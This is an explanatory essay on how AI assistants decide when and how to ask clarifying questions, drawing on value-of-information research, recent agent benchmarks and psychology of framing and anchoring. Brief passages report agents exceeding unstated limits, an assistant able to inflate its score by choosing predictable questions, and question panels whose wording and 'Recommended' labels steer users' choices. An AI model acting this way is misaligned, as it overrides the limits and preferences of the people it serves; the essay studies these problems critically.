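# Clarifying questions by AI assistants and the intentions they shape

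## What a clarifying question is meant to fix

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. Most requests leave open something that the assistant must decide in order to act, and researchers call these requests underspecified. For example, a request for a restaurant in Lisbon on Friday doesn't specify the price, the part of town or whether children are coming. A human assistant would guess some of this and ask about the rest. For a long time, AI assistants mostly guessed. They now ask increasingly often, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues note in *Is That Clear?* (2026), and several companies have built special panels for these questions into their products.

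The term "principal", borrowed from law and economics, means the person an assistant acts for. A clarifying question is meant to give the assistant information it lacks, which works only if the principal already has that information. Psychologists who study elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people to state what they prefer, have often found that people form a preference while answering, so the wording, the order and the choice of options help to produce the reply.

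### Ana's 20,000

Suppose Ana tells an assistant with access to her bank account to "invest 20,000 of my savings sensibly". The assistant could put the money in a global share fund, a government bond fund, or a fixed-term deposit, and a reasonable person could call any of these sensible. Ana has not said when she will need the money back, how large a loss she could bear, or whether she objects to owning shares in oil companies.

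Ana may already know what she means. Perhaps she read about investing last winter, decided that she should hold a cheap global share fund for fifteen years, and didn't say so in her message because that is what "sensibly" means to her. In that case she has a settled preference. It existed before anyone asked, and she would give the same answer if the assistant listed the funds in another order or worded their risks differently.

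Her preferences may instead conflict. She prefers a share fund to a savings account because inflation erodes savings. She prefers the savings account to a bond fund because the account's balance never falls. But she prefers the bond fund to the share fund because bonds swing less. Each choice makes sense alone, but together they form a circle, which makes her preferences incoherent. An assistant that asked about only one pair and put her money in whichever she preferred would choose shares, savings or bonds depending on which pair it asked about.

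Or Ana may have no preference yet. An aunt left her the money, it has sat in her current account since spring, and by "sensibly" she means she hopes somebody competent will deal with it. She has no real view on bonds. If the assistant asks, she will probably still answer, but her answer will be a constructed preference, one she forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

A person can be in a different one of these states on each point. Ana could be sure when she needs the money, be torn about risk, and have no view on oil companies. The assistant would see the same six words whichever states she was in.

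The case for asking is clearest when the user's preference is already settled. Ana knows the answer and can give it in a few seconds, while a wrong guess could do far more harm than that delay. OpenAI (2025), in an earlier version of the guidelines for its models, gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user firmly wanted to keep the files but didn't think they needed to say so. One question would have revealed that preference, and nobody would think the question had created it.

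Much technical work on clarifying questions assumes this situation from the start. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked why language models so often picked one reading of an ambiguous question and answered that. For example, when asked about "football", two leading models of the time each assumed one meaning of the word. The researchers suspected the training data, which partly consists of human ratings of single replies. A rater who sees only the next reply tends to prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one, to a clarifying question whose benefit is not yet visible. They instead rated clarifying questions by what happens after the user replies. Models trained this way scored about 5 percent better at giving each user the answer that user expected.

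Zhang and colleagues took factual questions for which human annotators had found several correct answers, and simulated one user for each answer, so that each user had a definite reading of the question in mind. When the model produced a clarifying question, a second model received that user's expected answer and wrote a reply to fit it. The reply could be informative or useless, but it could not be something the user had made up on the spot, because the simulation started with the answer the user wanted. This is a fair simplification for factual questions, since a person who types a question about football usually means one of the games.

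It is less obviously fair for choices. Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment in which people planned tasks such as buying and installing a smart lock. The brief set some requirements, such as installation within a week, and left other decisions to the participant, such as whether to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about these open decisions, and the researchers describe its questions as eliciting preferences. Some participants no doubt had a view about installing locks. Others had presumably never considered it until the question appeared with two options underneath, and they were more like Ana with her aunt's money than Ana with her fifteen-year plan.

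### Preferences and intentions

A person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher, and she can do so without any thought of acting. Ana may prefer sailing to gardening all her life without ever sailing. An intention is a plan that a person has committed to carrying out. The difference matters for what an assistant is trying to find out when it asks a clarifying question, because assistants act on instructions, and an instruction normally expresses an intention.

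The standard philosophical account of intentions as plans comes from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He pointed out that the plans people commit themselves to are nearly always partial. Ana, for example, intends to visit Porto in June but has not chosen a hotel or a flight, and does not need to yet. Because she has this intention, she stops reconsidering where to go, rules out conflicting plans such as a course in Berlin the same week, and must eventually find a way to get to Porto. Bratman thought people had good reason to settle the outline of a plan early and leave the details until they matter, because they have limited time to deliberate and cannot foresee much of what will affect those details.

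On this account, a request can be underspecified without being badly written. Ana's six words may fully and accurately report an incomplete plan, since she intends to invest the money but has not yet decided how. Assuming that the right question will always extract a missing part of the message overlooks this possibility. When the gap is in the plan, the assistant's question starts the deliberation that Bratman's planner puts off until later, and the assistant decides when it starts and which options it covers.

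Bratman also held that intentions have to be consistent with each other in a way that desires do not. A person can want both growth and safety for years without being irrational, but she cannot rationally intend to put all of the same 20,000 into shares and also into a savings account. A clarifying question reaches Ana with conflicting preferences just before an order is placed. Her conflict did no harm until then, but now she has to resolve it, perhaps in a few seconds and on terms that the assistant has drafted.

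### Doing what the principal wants

Asking has such appeal partly because of a particular view of what it means to build AI well. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, calls the aim intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he described it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its principal likes them has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano's earlier post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) separated the problem of getting an AI to try from other problems, such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". An assistant built to this specification seems to need no theory of human values to help Ana, such as an account of what a good life for her would be or how a wise saver weighs growth against peace of mind. It seems to need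 only to notice that it does not know what she wants, care about finding out, and ask her.

This saving is real, and it is largely why people treat clarification as a safety measure as well as a convenience. But the saving depends on Ana wanting something. Christiano saw this difficulty and conceded that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human, was even more problematic than "trying". He said he had an idealization in mind that was hard to define, and he counted working out its meaning as part of the alignment problem. He also said that an aligned AI would try to clarify its principal's preferences in the way she wants. That is sensible, but the same difficulty recurs, because if Ana has no view on bonds, she is unlikely to have one on how an assistant should ask her about them.

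### How assistants ask now

The simplest format is a question in ordinary text, to which the principal types a reply. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, first used this format in its programming tool Claude Code but later moved away from it. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar explains that answering plain-text questions seemed to take users longer than it should. His team first let the model attach questions to a finished plan, but it was unclear what to do when the answers contradicted the plan. Next they asked the model to write questions in a fixed layout that the program could turn into buttons, but it would add stray sentences or drop options. The team settled on a dedicated function that the model can call at any point. It opens a panel of questions and halts the work until the user has answered.

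According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, such a panel can hold one to four questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes the questions and options. The developer's application displays them and returns the user's choices, but the developer cannot add questions to the panel. The panel also has no free-text field by default. Anthropic tells developers that the options "won't always cover what users want" and shows them how to add an "Other" choice. Its stated reason for the questions is that they help Claude "match the user's preferences rather than guessing", which assumes that the user already has those preferences.

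Glean, a company that sells AI search and assistants to businesses, uses much the same design. According to Glean's *Clarifying questions*, a user who requests a substantial piece of work may see one to three questions, each with two to four clickable options, a text field labeled "Something else" and a button for skipping. A user who asks for a customer presentation might choose between "Executive first call", "Business + technical buyers" and "Technical deep dive". If the user skips, the assistant proceeds on what Glean calls reasonable defaults. It does not ask when someone only wants a fact or a document, because correcting a wrong answer then takes seconds, much less time than correcting a presentation.

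Some panels also contain advice. Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a lesson for programmers, describes questions with recommendations and an explanation under each option. One coding tool's instructions require its model to put any option it recommends first and add the word "Recommended" to the label.

In Ana's case, the panel might show the question "What matters most for this money?" and offer long-term growth (recommended), steady income, or quick access. She can tap one in two seconds, which is a real benefit that companies are right to want. But by the time she taps, the assistant has already decided to ask about her goals rather than, say, her debts. It has also divided the possible goals into three, listed one first and recommended it, and chosen what happens if she skips the question. A plain-text question would have left more of these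 decisions to Ana, but answering it would have taken her more effort.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some guidance on when their models should ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's is in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the new version, the model should seek clarification as needed and check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection. Anthropic tells developers that Claude asks when a task has several valid approaches and it needs more direction.

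Neither company wants its model to ask a question every time. In *Our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while keeping its side effects under control. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection in the October revision on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. An assistant that remembers Ana's worries about her pension may not need to ask about risk.

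In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgment for the person's. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude as the user's decision. Asking is the natural alternative, since the user can see the question and has the last word. But the assistant's judgment may still affect the result, depending on what the user already had in mind.

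If Ana taps "long-term growth", her answer may report an intention, complete one, or create one. She may have intended growth all along. She may have meant the money to help her retire early, but not worked out which fund that called for until she saw the options. Or nothing she had planned or cared about favored growth over the other two options, and she would have tapped "steady income" if it had been listed first and marked as recommended. In that case, the question helped create the intention that the assistant then carries out. The assistant receives the same answer in all three cases and buys the same fund.

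## How an assistant decides whether to ask and what to ask

Before asking Ana anything, the assistant has to judge whether a question is worth her time and, if so, which one to ask. Decision theorists developed a method for making this kind of judgment in the 1960s. It uses the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before making it. Several research groups have now built the method into AI assistants.

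### The value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for an assistant based on a language model. The assistant starts with a list of things the principal might want and gives each a probability. It also needs a number, called a utility, for how good each possible action would be in each case. From these it finds the action with the highest expected utility now. Then it takes a candidate question and predicts how likely each answer is. For each answer, it revises its probabilities and finds the action that would then be best. The net value of question q is

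net value(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b) − c

Here y ranges over the possible answers, each with probability p(y), b is the assistant's beliefs about what the principal wants, V is the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs, and c is the utility the principal loses by reading and answering. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs on the answer, and repeats. It acts once no question has a positive net value.

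Suppose the assistant has narrowed what Ana means by "sensibly" to two portfolios, one for growth and one cautious, and thinks she is equally likely to want either. Buying the one she wants is worth 10 and buying the other is worth 0, so if the assistant buys one now, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Suppose also that people name the portfolio they want 90 percent of the time. If the assistant asks and buys the portfolio Ana names, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Subtracting 1 for the time and attention answering takes leaves 8. That is 3 more than buying now, so the assistant should ask.

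Small changes to these numbers can reverse the decision. If the assistant were already 80 percent sure that Ana wanted growth, buying at once would also yield 8, so asking would gain nothing. At 90 percent, the question would be worthless even with no penalty for asking, because an answer of "cautious" would only bring the odds back to even, which is no reason to switch. But if a match were worth 100, the assistant should keep asking until it was 89 percent sure. Dong and colleagues object to the simpler rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because the right threshold depends on the stakes and the penalty for asking.

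An informative question can also be useless if its answer wouldn't change the decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant planning a candy blend from records that list the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting either price lowers the expected profit. But only correcting the maltose price changes the best recipe, so only that price is worth asking about.

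### If Ana has no preference

Now suppose Ana has never formed a view on the two portfolios. The assistant cannot see this, so it repeats the calculation and again finds that asking yields 8. The 10 points were for matching what she wants, and the 90 percent was the chance that her answer reports it correctly. But if she doesn't want either portfolio more than the other, she has no preference for her answer to report. When she taps "growth" and the assistant buys growth, the calculation still counts a probable match with what she wants, although the portfolio matches only the option she tapped.

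This imaginary gain comes from assuming that Ana's preference is fixed before the question, and that the question affects only what the assistant learns and doesn't change Ana. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes the second assumption explicit in an appendix, where it limits a proof to questions that "change only information". It proves a version of the well-known result that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question never makes the decision worse on average, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and buy what it would have bought anyway.

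This reassurance no longer holds if the question can change how Ana feels about the options. She might have been content with either portfolio, but being asked whether she could bear to lose a third of her money might leave her content with neither.

The formula does not account for which preferences would be better for Ana to end up with. If the question leaves her wanting growth, buying growth gives her what she wants, and that may be a real gain. But another question might have left her wanting the cautious portfolio, and the assistant could have matched that preference equally well. An assistant scored on matches could also raise its score by choosing questions whose answers it can predict.

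The first assumption is easier to relax. The assistant could add "no preference" to its list of possibilities and count both portfolios as equally good in that case. If s is the probability that Ana has a settled preference, asking now improves the decision by 4s on average. After subtracting 1 for asking, the net value is 4s − 1, so the question is worth asking only if s is above one quarter. At one half, the net value falls from 3 to 1. However, s is hard to estimate, and Ana's answer is little help because people without a view often tap an option too.

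*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system that asks people about matters such as food and drink, turns their answers into written rules, and revises the rules when its decisions go wrong. The paper's first stated assumption is that preferences are "stable over the deployment horizon". The system therefore treats an unexpected failure as a sign that it may have misunderstood the person, and doesn't consider whether the person's preferences have changed.

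### Assistants that do the calculation

A language model has no explicit probabilities for what Ana might want, so these systems prompt it to estimate them. Dong and colleagues then add an imagined question and answer to the conversation and prompt the model again to see how its estimates change. They allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because the calculation needs a finite list of answers, which is another reason, besides the user's convenience, for an assistant to offer buttons.

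They tested the method on several tasks, including guessing an animal from a set of 100, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease from a set of 15, worth 10 points. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one comparison, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But with a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An assistant that calculated accurately should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

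REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also writes its own questions. In a test on ambiguous factual queries, it drafts five guesses at what the user means and five possible questions, then simulates how the user would reply to each question if each guess were right. The user can set how many words they are willing to read and write.

In another test, REVOIR prepared meals in a simulated household for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With a few example people to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of these preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In the test on factual queries, REVOIR asked less often when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Glean's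 policy of not asking before simple lookups follows the same logic.

The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by how much it expects the answers to reduce uncertainty about the person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this is a special case of the value of information, with certainty in place of usefulness. Bose and colleagues' system first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences go together. For example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their profile.

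The researchers measured how well the resulting answers suited each user, on a scale where 0 was a generic answer and 100 was an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Their system averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for a model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. A method that asked no questions and assumed every user had the population's average preferences scored about 75.5, so the system's five questions added only about five points.

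Bose and colleagues do allow for people with no preference. Their simulated users care about only two to four points per task and say they have no strong preference when the system asks about anything else. Ana may not tell the assistant when she has no preference. The researchers also say they do not address "helping users form preferences they have not yet considered". In all three groups' main experiments, the right answer existed before the assistant asked anything, so the results show how well the systems find existing preferences but cannot show how the questions affect people who have none.

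### Whose tastes a guess serves

If averages predict people so well, an assistant might seem better off guessing. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use a simple mathematical model to show who pays for this. A person's preferences consist of n yes-or-no features, such as whether each part of a trip should be cheap or expensive. People belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each person departs from the group's taste on each feature with probability p, which is less than one half. The assistant knows p and the sizes of the groups, but not which group the person belongs to. It asks about k features, guesses the other n − k, and gets B of those wrong. The person's utility is

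U = n − k − B

Asking a question therefore loses the assistant one point, the same as a wrong guess. Since getting the feature it asks about right gains at most one point, asking can improve the total score only if the answer also reveals something about other features.

With ten features, two groups of equal size, and p = 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing gets half the features right, for an expected utility of 5. If it asks about one feature and fills in the other nine to match the answer, each of the nine is right 82 percent of the time, and the expected utility rises to about 7.4. A second question would lower it. If p were above one third, even one question would not be worth asking, because the answer would be too weak a guide to the other nine features.

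If 90 percent of people are in one group, the assistant can guess the majority's taste on every feature and get 8.2 right on average. Any question would lower that average, so an assistant that maximizes average utility asks nothing. The average is then 9 for the majority and 1 for the minority. Asking a single question and filling in the other features to match the answer would give both groups about 7.4. Each member of the minority would gain more than six points and each member of the majority would lose less than two, but the majority is nine times as large.

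Park and colleagues then give more weight to the people who do worst. They tested this on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, with a penalty of 0.3 of a correct guess for each question. Four questions gave the highest average utility. As they increased the weight on people who did badly, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. This depends on the penalty being fairly small. In the theoretical model, where each question loses a full point, extreme concern for the worst-off eventually brings the best number back to zero.

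The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers acknowledge that real assistants know less about the population and that some people find questions more burdensome than others do. The model also assumes that everyone has complete preferences from the start, which fits poorly with one of the researchers' own examples. A traveler planning a visit to an unfamiliar city does not know what type of visitor she is, yet in the model she has a true answer when the assistant asks which of two sights she would prefer.

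Still, the result matters for someone like Ana even if she has no preference. If the assistant doesn't ask, it will probably give her what most people who write "sensibly" want. Her portfolio will then reflect other people's tastes, and she may never learn that there was a choice. A question may influence her, but she would at least know she had a choice.

### Why models guessed, and what has changed

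Few assistants make these calculations explicitly. Most ask or guess out of habits learned in training, and earlier models learned to guess. One likely cause, which Zhang and colleagues suspected, is that human raters judged single replies and so never saw a question lead to a better answer later in the conversation.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, made the same diagnosis and added another cause. A rater is usually not the person who needs help, so the rater may misjudge what that person wants and may like longer answers than that person would. They sampled 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and a classifier labeled more than 23 percent as missing something critical. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, tended to answer such requests directly or hedge with a long reply covering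 many possible cases, and it seldom asked a short question.

When Zhang and colleagues trained models on later turns instead, they settled ties in favor of answering directly, so that the models would not learn to ask needlessly. The models became about 3 percent more accurate at judging when a question was necessary. Companies have since added question panels, but models still tend to answer without asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes language models as trained mainly to answer, with little training in when or how to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models that reason before replying generally asked fewer clarifying questions at higher reasoning effort. The models seemed to use the extra effort to improve the answer, without checking whether they had understood the request.

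How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that manages the model's context and tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses and ran them 20,160 times on complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. When the researchers left out or blurred the limits on what an agent was allowed to do, the agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits fell by 73 percentage points. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would mostly have helped them finish incomplete work, and would not have prevented most of these violations. An agent that has not been told about a restriction can carry on without noticing, whereas a missing file gives it an obvious reason to ask.

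When today's models ask questions, they often ask about the wrong thing. Tang and colleagues gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in which another party held facts missing from the request. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In a ride-planning task, for example, the first vehicle's return deadline affected the best plan, but the second vehicle's did not. The models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start.

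The same study suggests the 90 percent in Ana's example may be too high. When 19 human participants replied to a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left it out only 7 percent of the time. An assistant that uses a simulated user to predict answers may therefore overestimate how much people's answers will tell it.

Making a model ask more often doesn't solve the problem either. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated people of different ages and backgrounds asked agents to carry out tasks on websites. Only 24 percent of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the person had left out. The researchers then forced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the simulated people's requests, its completion score fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks such as sending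 an email or booking a stay, where it received the full original instruction, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered the extra question with constraints that were not in the instruction. In the standard calculation, the only drawback of a needless question is the trouble of answering it, but here the answer also gave the agent new requirements to follow.

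## How the wording of a question helps produce the answer

The systems described so far allow for mistaken answers but assume that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. Psychologists and economists have found that small changes in a question that shouldn't matter to anyone with a settled preference push many people's answers the same way, which is harder to allow for. A common explanation is that many of these people construct their preferences as they answer.

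Researchers have run experiments of this kind since the 1940s, and some of the famous ones have held up much better than others.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

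Students who had picked the safer of two bets put a higher price on the riskier one 83 percent of the time, even though someone who would rather play a bet should also want more money for it. Carelessness can't explain the pattern, because the opposite contradiction, picking the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, occurred only 6 percent of the time. Indifference can't explain it either, because the students had rated their preferences just as strong when they later contradicted themselves as when they didn't.

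Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the form of the answer changes which feature of a bet gets the most weight. Because a price is an amount of money, people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. People chose the safer bet more often when the riskier bet's possible loss was larger by comparison (a correlation of 0.82), but this had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two possible winnings predicted which bet got the higher price (0.55) but not which one people chose (−0.03).

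The effect shrank when students named the most they would pay for a bet, because buyers are less inclined than sellers to overprice a long shot. The share of safer choices that students contradicted with their prices fell to 51 percent, while the share of long-shot choices they contradicted rose to 27 percent. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. They contradicted 56 percent of their safer choices and 11 percent of their long-shot choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

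Economists were slow to believe this. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They considered how the psychologists' procedure might have produced the result, such as through weak incentives or confusion, and designed experiments to rule out these explanations, but the reversals remained. In their first experiment, people who had picked the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56 percent of the time when nothing was at stake and 70 percent of the time when they played for money.

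An assistant faces the same choice of format. It can ask Ana to pick between a share fund and a bond fund, or ask how much of her 20,000 she wants to put in each. The result for bets may not carry over exactly, but asking for an amount may well direct her attention to possible gains, while asking for a choice may direct it to possible losses.

### The same outcome in other words

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain program. A second group chose between the same two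 programs, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain program.

These two figures also limit how many students can have had a settled preference. If the two groups were alike, at most 22 percent would have chosen the certain program under both descriptions, and at most 28 percent would have chosen the gamble under both. At least half of the students would therefore have answered differently if they had read the other version.

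Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by the starting point people use to judge an outcome. The first wording leads people to start from 600 deaths and count lives saved as gains, while the second leads them to start from no deaths and count deaths as losses. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when choosing between gains, and to gamble when choosing between losses. Suppose Ana's shares have fallen from 20,000 to 13,000 and the assistant asks whether to move the money to a savings account. It could say that moving now keeps 13,000 safe, or that it makes a loss of 7,000 final. If Ana responds as the students did, the second version would make her more likely to keep the shares.

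In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples from several countries. Ten replicated consistently, including the effect from the disease problem, though that effect was only about half as large as in 1981.

Researchers still dispute what this framing effect means. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the two versions different problems. In his experiments, the effect vanished when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson of the research blog Data Colada also added the word "exactly" and found that the effect remained. If Mandel is right, some framing effects occur because people sensibly read meaning into a choice of words. Their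 answers would then look more rational, but the assistant's wording would still have changed them.

Splitting one decision into several questions can also change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73 percent, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, chosen by 3 percent, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 students saw the combined amounts for each pair, all of them chose the better one. If an assistant's panel asks about growth in one question and safety in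 the next, the person has to work out how the choices combine.

### Earlier questions and listed answers

In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let reporters from communist countries come in and send home the news as they saw it. About 36 percent of respondents said yes. The pollsters first asked other respondents whether communist countries should let American reporters do the same, and nearly all agreed. When these respondents were then asked about communist reporters, about 73 percent said yes. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, who published the result in 1950, attributed the difference to a norm of reciprocity, in which people who had just claimed a right for their own side found it awkward to deny it to the other.

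Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller gap, with 55 percent saying yes when the question came first and 75 percent when it came second. Klein and colleagues replaced the communist countries with North Korea, or with a suitable rival for samples outside the United States, and found the effect again.

Neither answer is clearly the true one. The first question reminded people of fairness, which many of them do care about. Without it, they were presumably thinking about communists, whom they had reasons to distrust. Each answer expresses something the person holds, and the order of the questions affected which consideration had more weight. Similarly, if an assistant asks Ana whether she worries about climate change before asking whether she would hold oil shares, it gives that worry more weight in her answer. Asking about her retirement income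 first would make a different answer more likely.

People also draw information from the listed answers. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16 percent reported more than two and a half hours. When the scale started at two and a half hours, 38 percent did. People apparently took the middle of the scale to be the normal amount and placed themselves around it, even though the question was about their behavior and had a correct answer. Klein and colleagues confirmed this effect and a result from 1941, when 62 percent of Americans said the country should not "allow" speeches against democracy but only 46 percent said it should "forbid" them.

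A panel with four buttons likewise shows Ana what people in her position normally want. The order of the buttons may also matter. Researchers have tested this with automated investment advice.

### Arbitrary starting points

A number in a question can pull the answer toward it. Psychologists call such a number an anchor. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the highest price they would pay. The students knew that they might have to buy one of the products on these terms. Those with digits in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

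The same students still ranked similar items consistently. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better of two wines above the lesser one. They knew which item they preferred but had little idea how much money either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues then tested whether direct experience would help, using a product with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. In this second experiment, 132 people heard the noise for 30 seconds. Two thirds were then asked whether they would hypothetically listen again for either 10 cents or 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. Over nine rounds, everyone named the payment they would require to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in almost the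 same proportions. The gap between them did not close over the nine rounds, even though they had become familiar with the noise.

Another experiment varied the order of three anchors. Some students met 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, each with a different noise, and others met the same amounts in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three amounts, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63. The first anchor had counted for more than the last. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, make a somewhat arbitrary first decision within it, and treat that decision as a precedent for similar ones.

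This finding undermines an obvious way of checking Ana's answer, which is to ask a follow-up question and see whether her two answers fit together. If her first answer was arbitrary and she used it to form the second, they will fit together well, and the assistant will be more confident for no good reason.

Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results, so it is unclear how far to trust it. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who used the same procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team of economists reported that they had failed to replicate the experiment, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* on Data Colada, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

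Anchoring in general is much better supported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, finds an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between responses to high and low anchors. This is a large effect, and it stays large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, as the social security digits were. A preprint of the same work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports that people who know more about the subject are less affected.

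So the most startling version, in which random numbers determine what people will pay, is also the least well supported. But an assistant's numbers are rarely random. If it asks Ana whether she could accept a fall of 30 percent, she may reasonably suppose that falls of 30 percent are typical. She might then learn something useful from the number, but it might also change how large a fall she says she could accept.

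### Which reasons come to mind first

Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and colleagues have tried to explain several of these effects through memory. According to their query theory, a person who has to value something silently asks herself a series of questions, such as why she should buy it and why she shouldn't. She answers the first question most fully, because recalling one set of reasons makes it temporarily harder to recall the opposite set. Changing the order of the questions therefore changes the balance of reasons she recalls, even if her knowledge and beliefs stay the same.

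Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested this in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) with a well-known puzzle. People who have just received a coffee mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as people without one would need to choose cash over a mug. The usual explanation is that owners dread the loss. The researchers asked people to type their thoughts as they decided, and found that owners and non-owners considered the merits of the mug and of the money in a different order. When the researchers reversed that order, the gap disappeared. They also created a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug.

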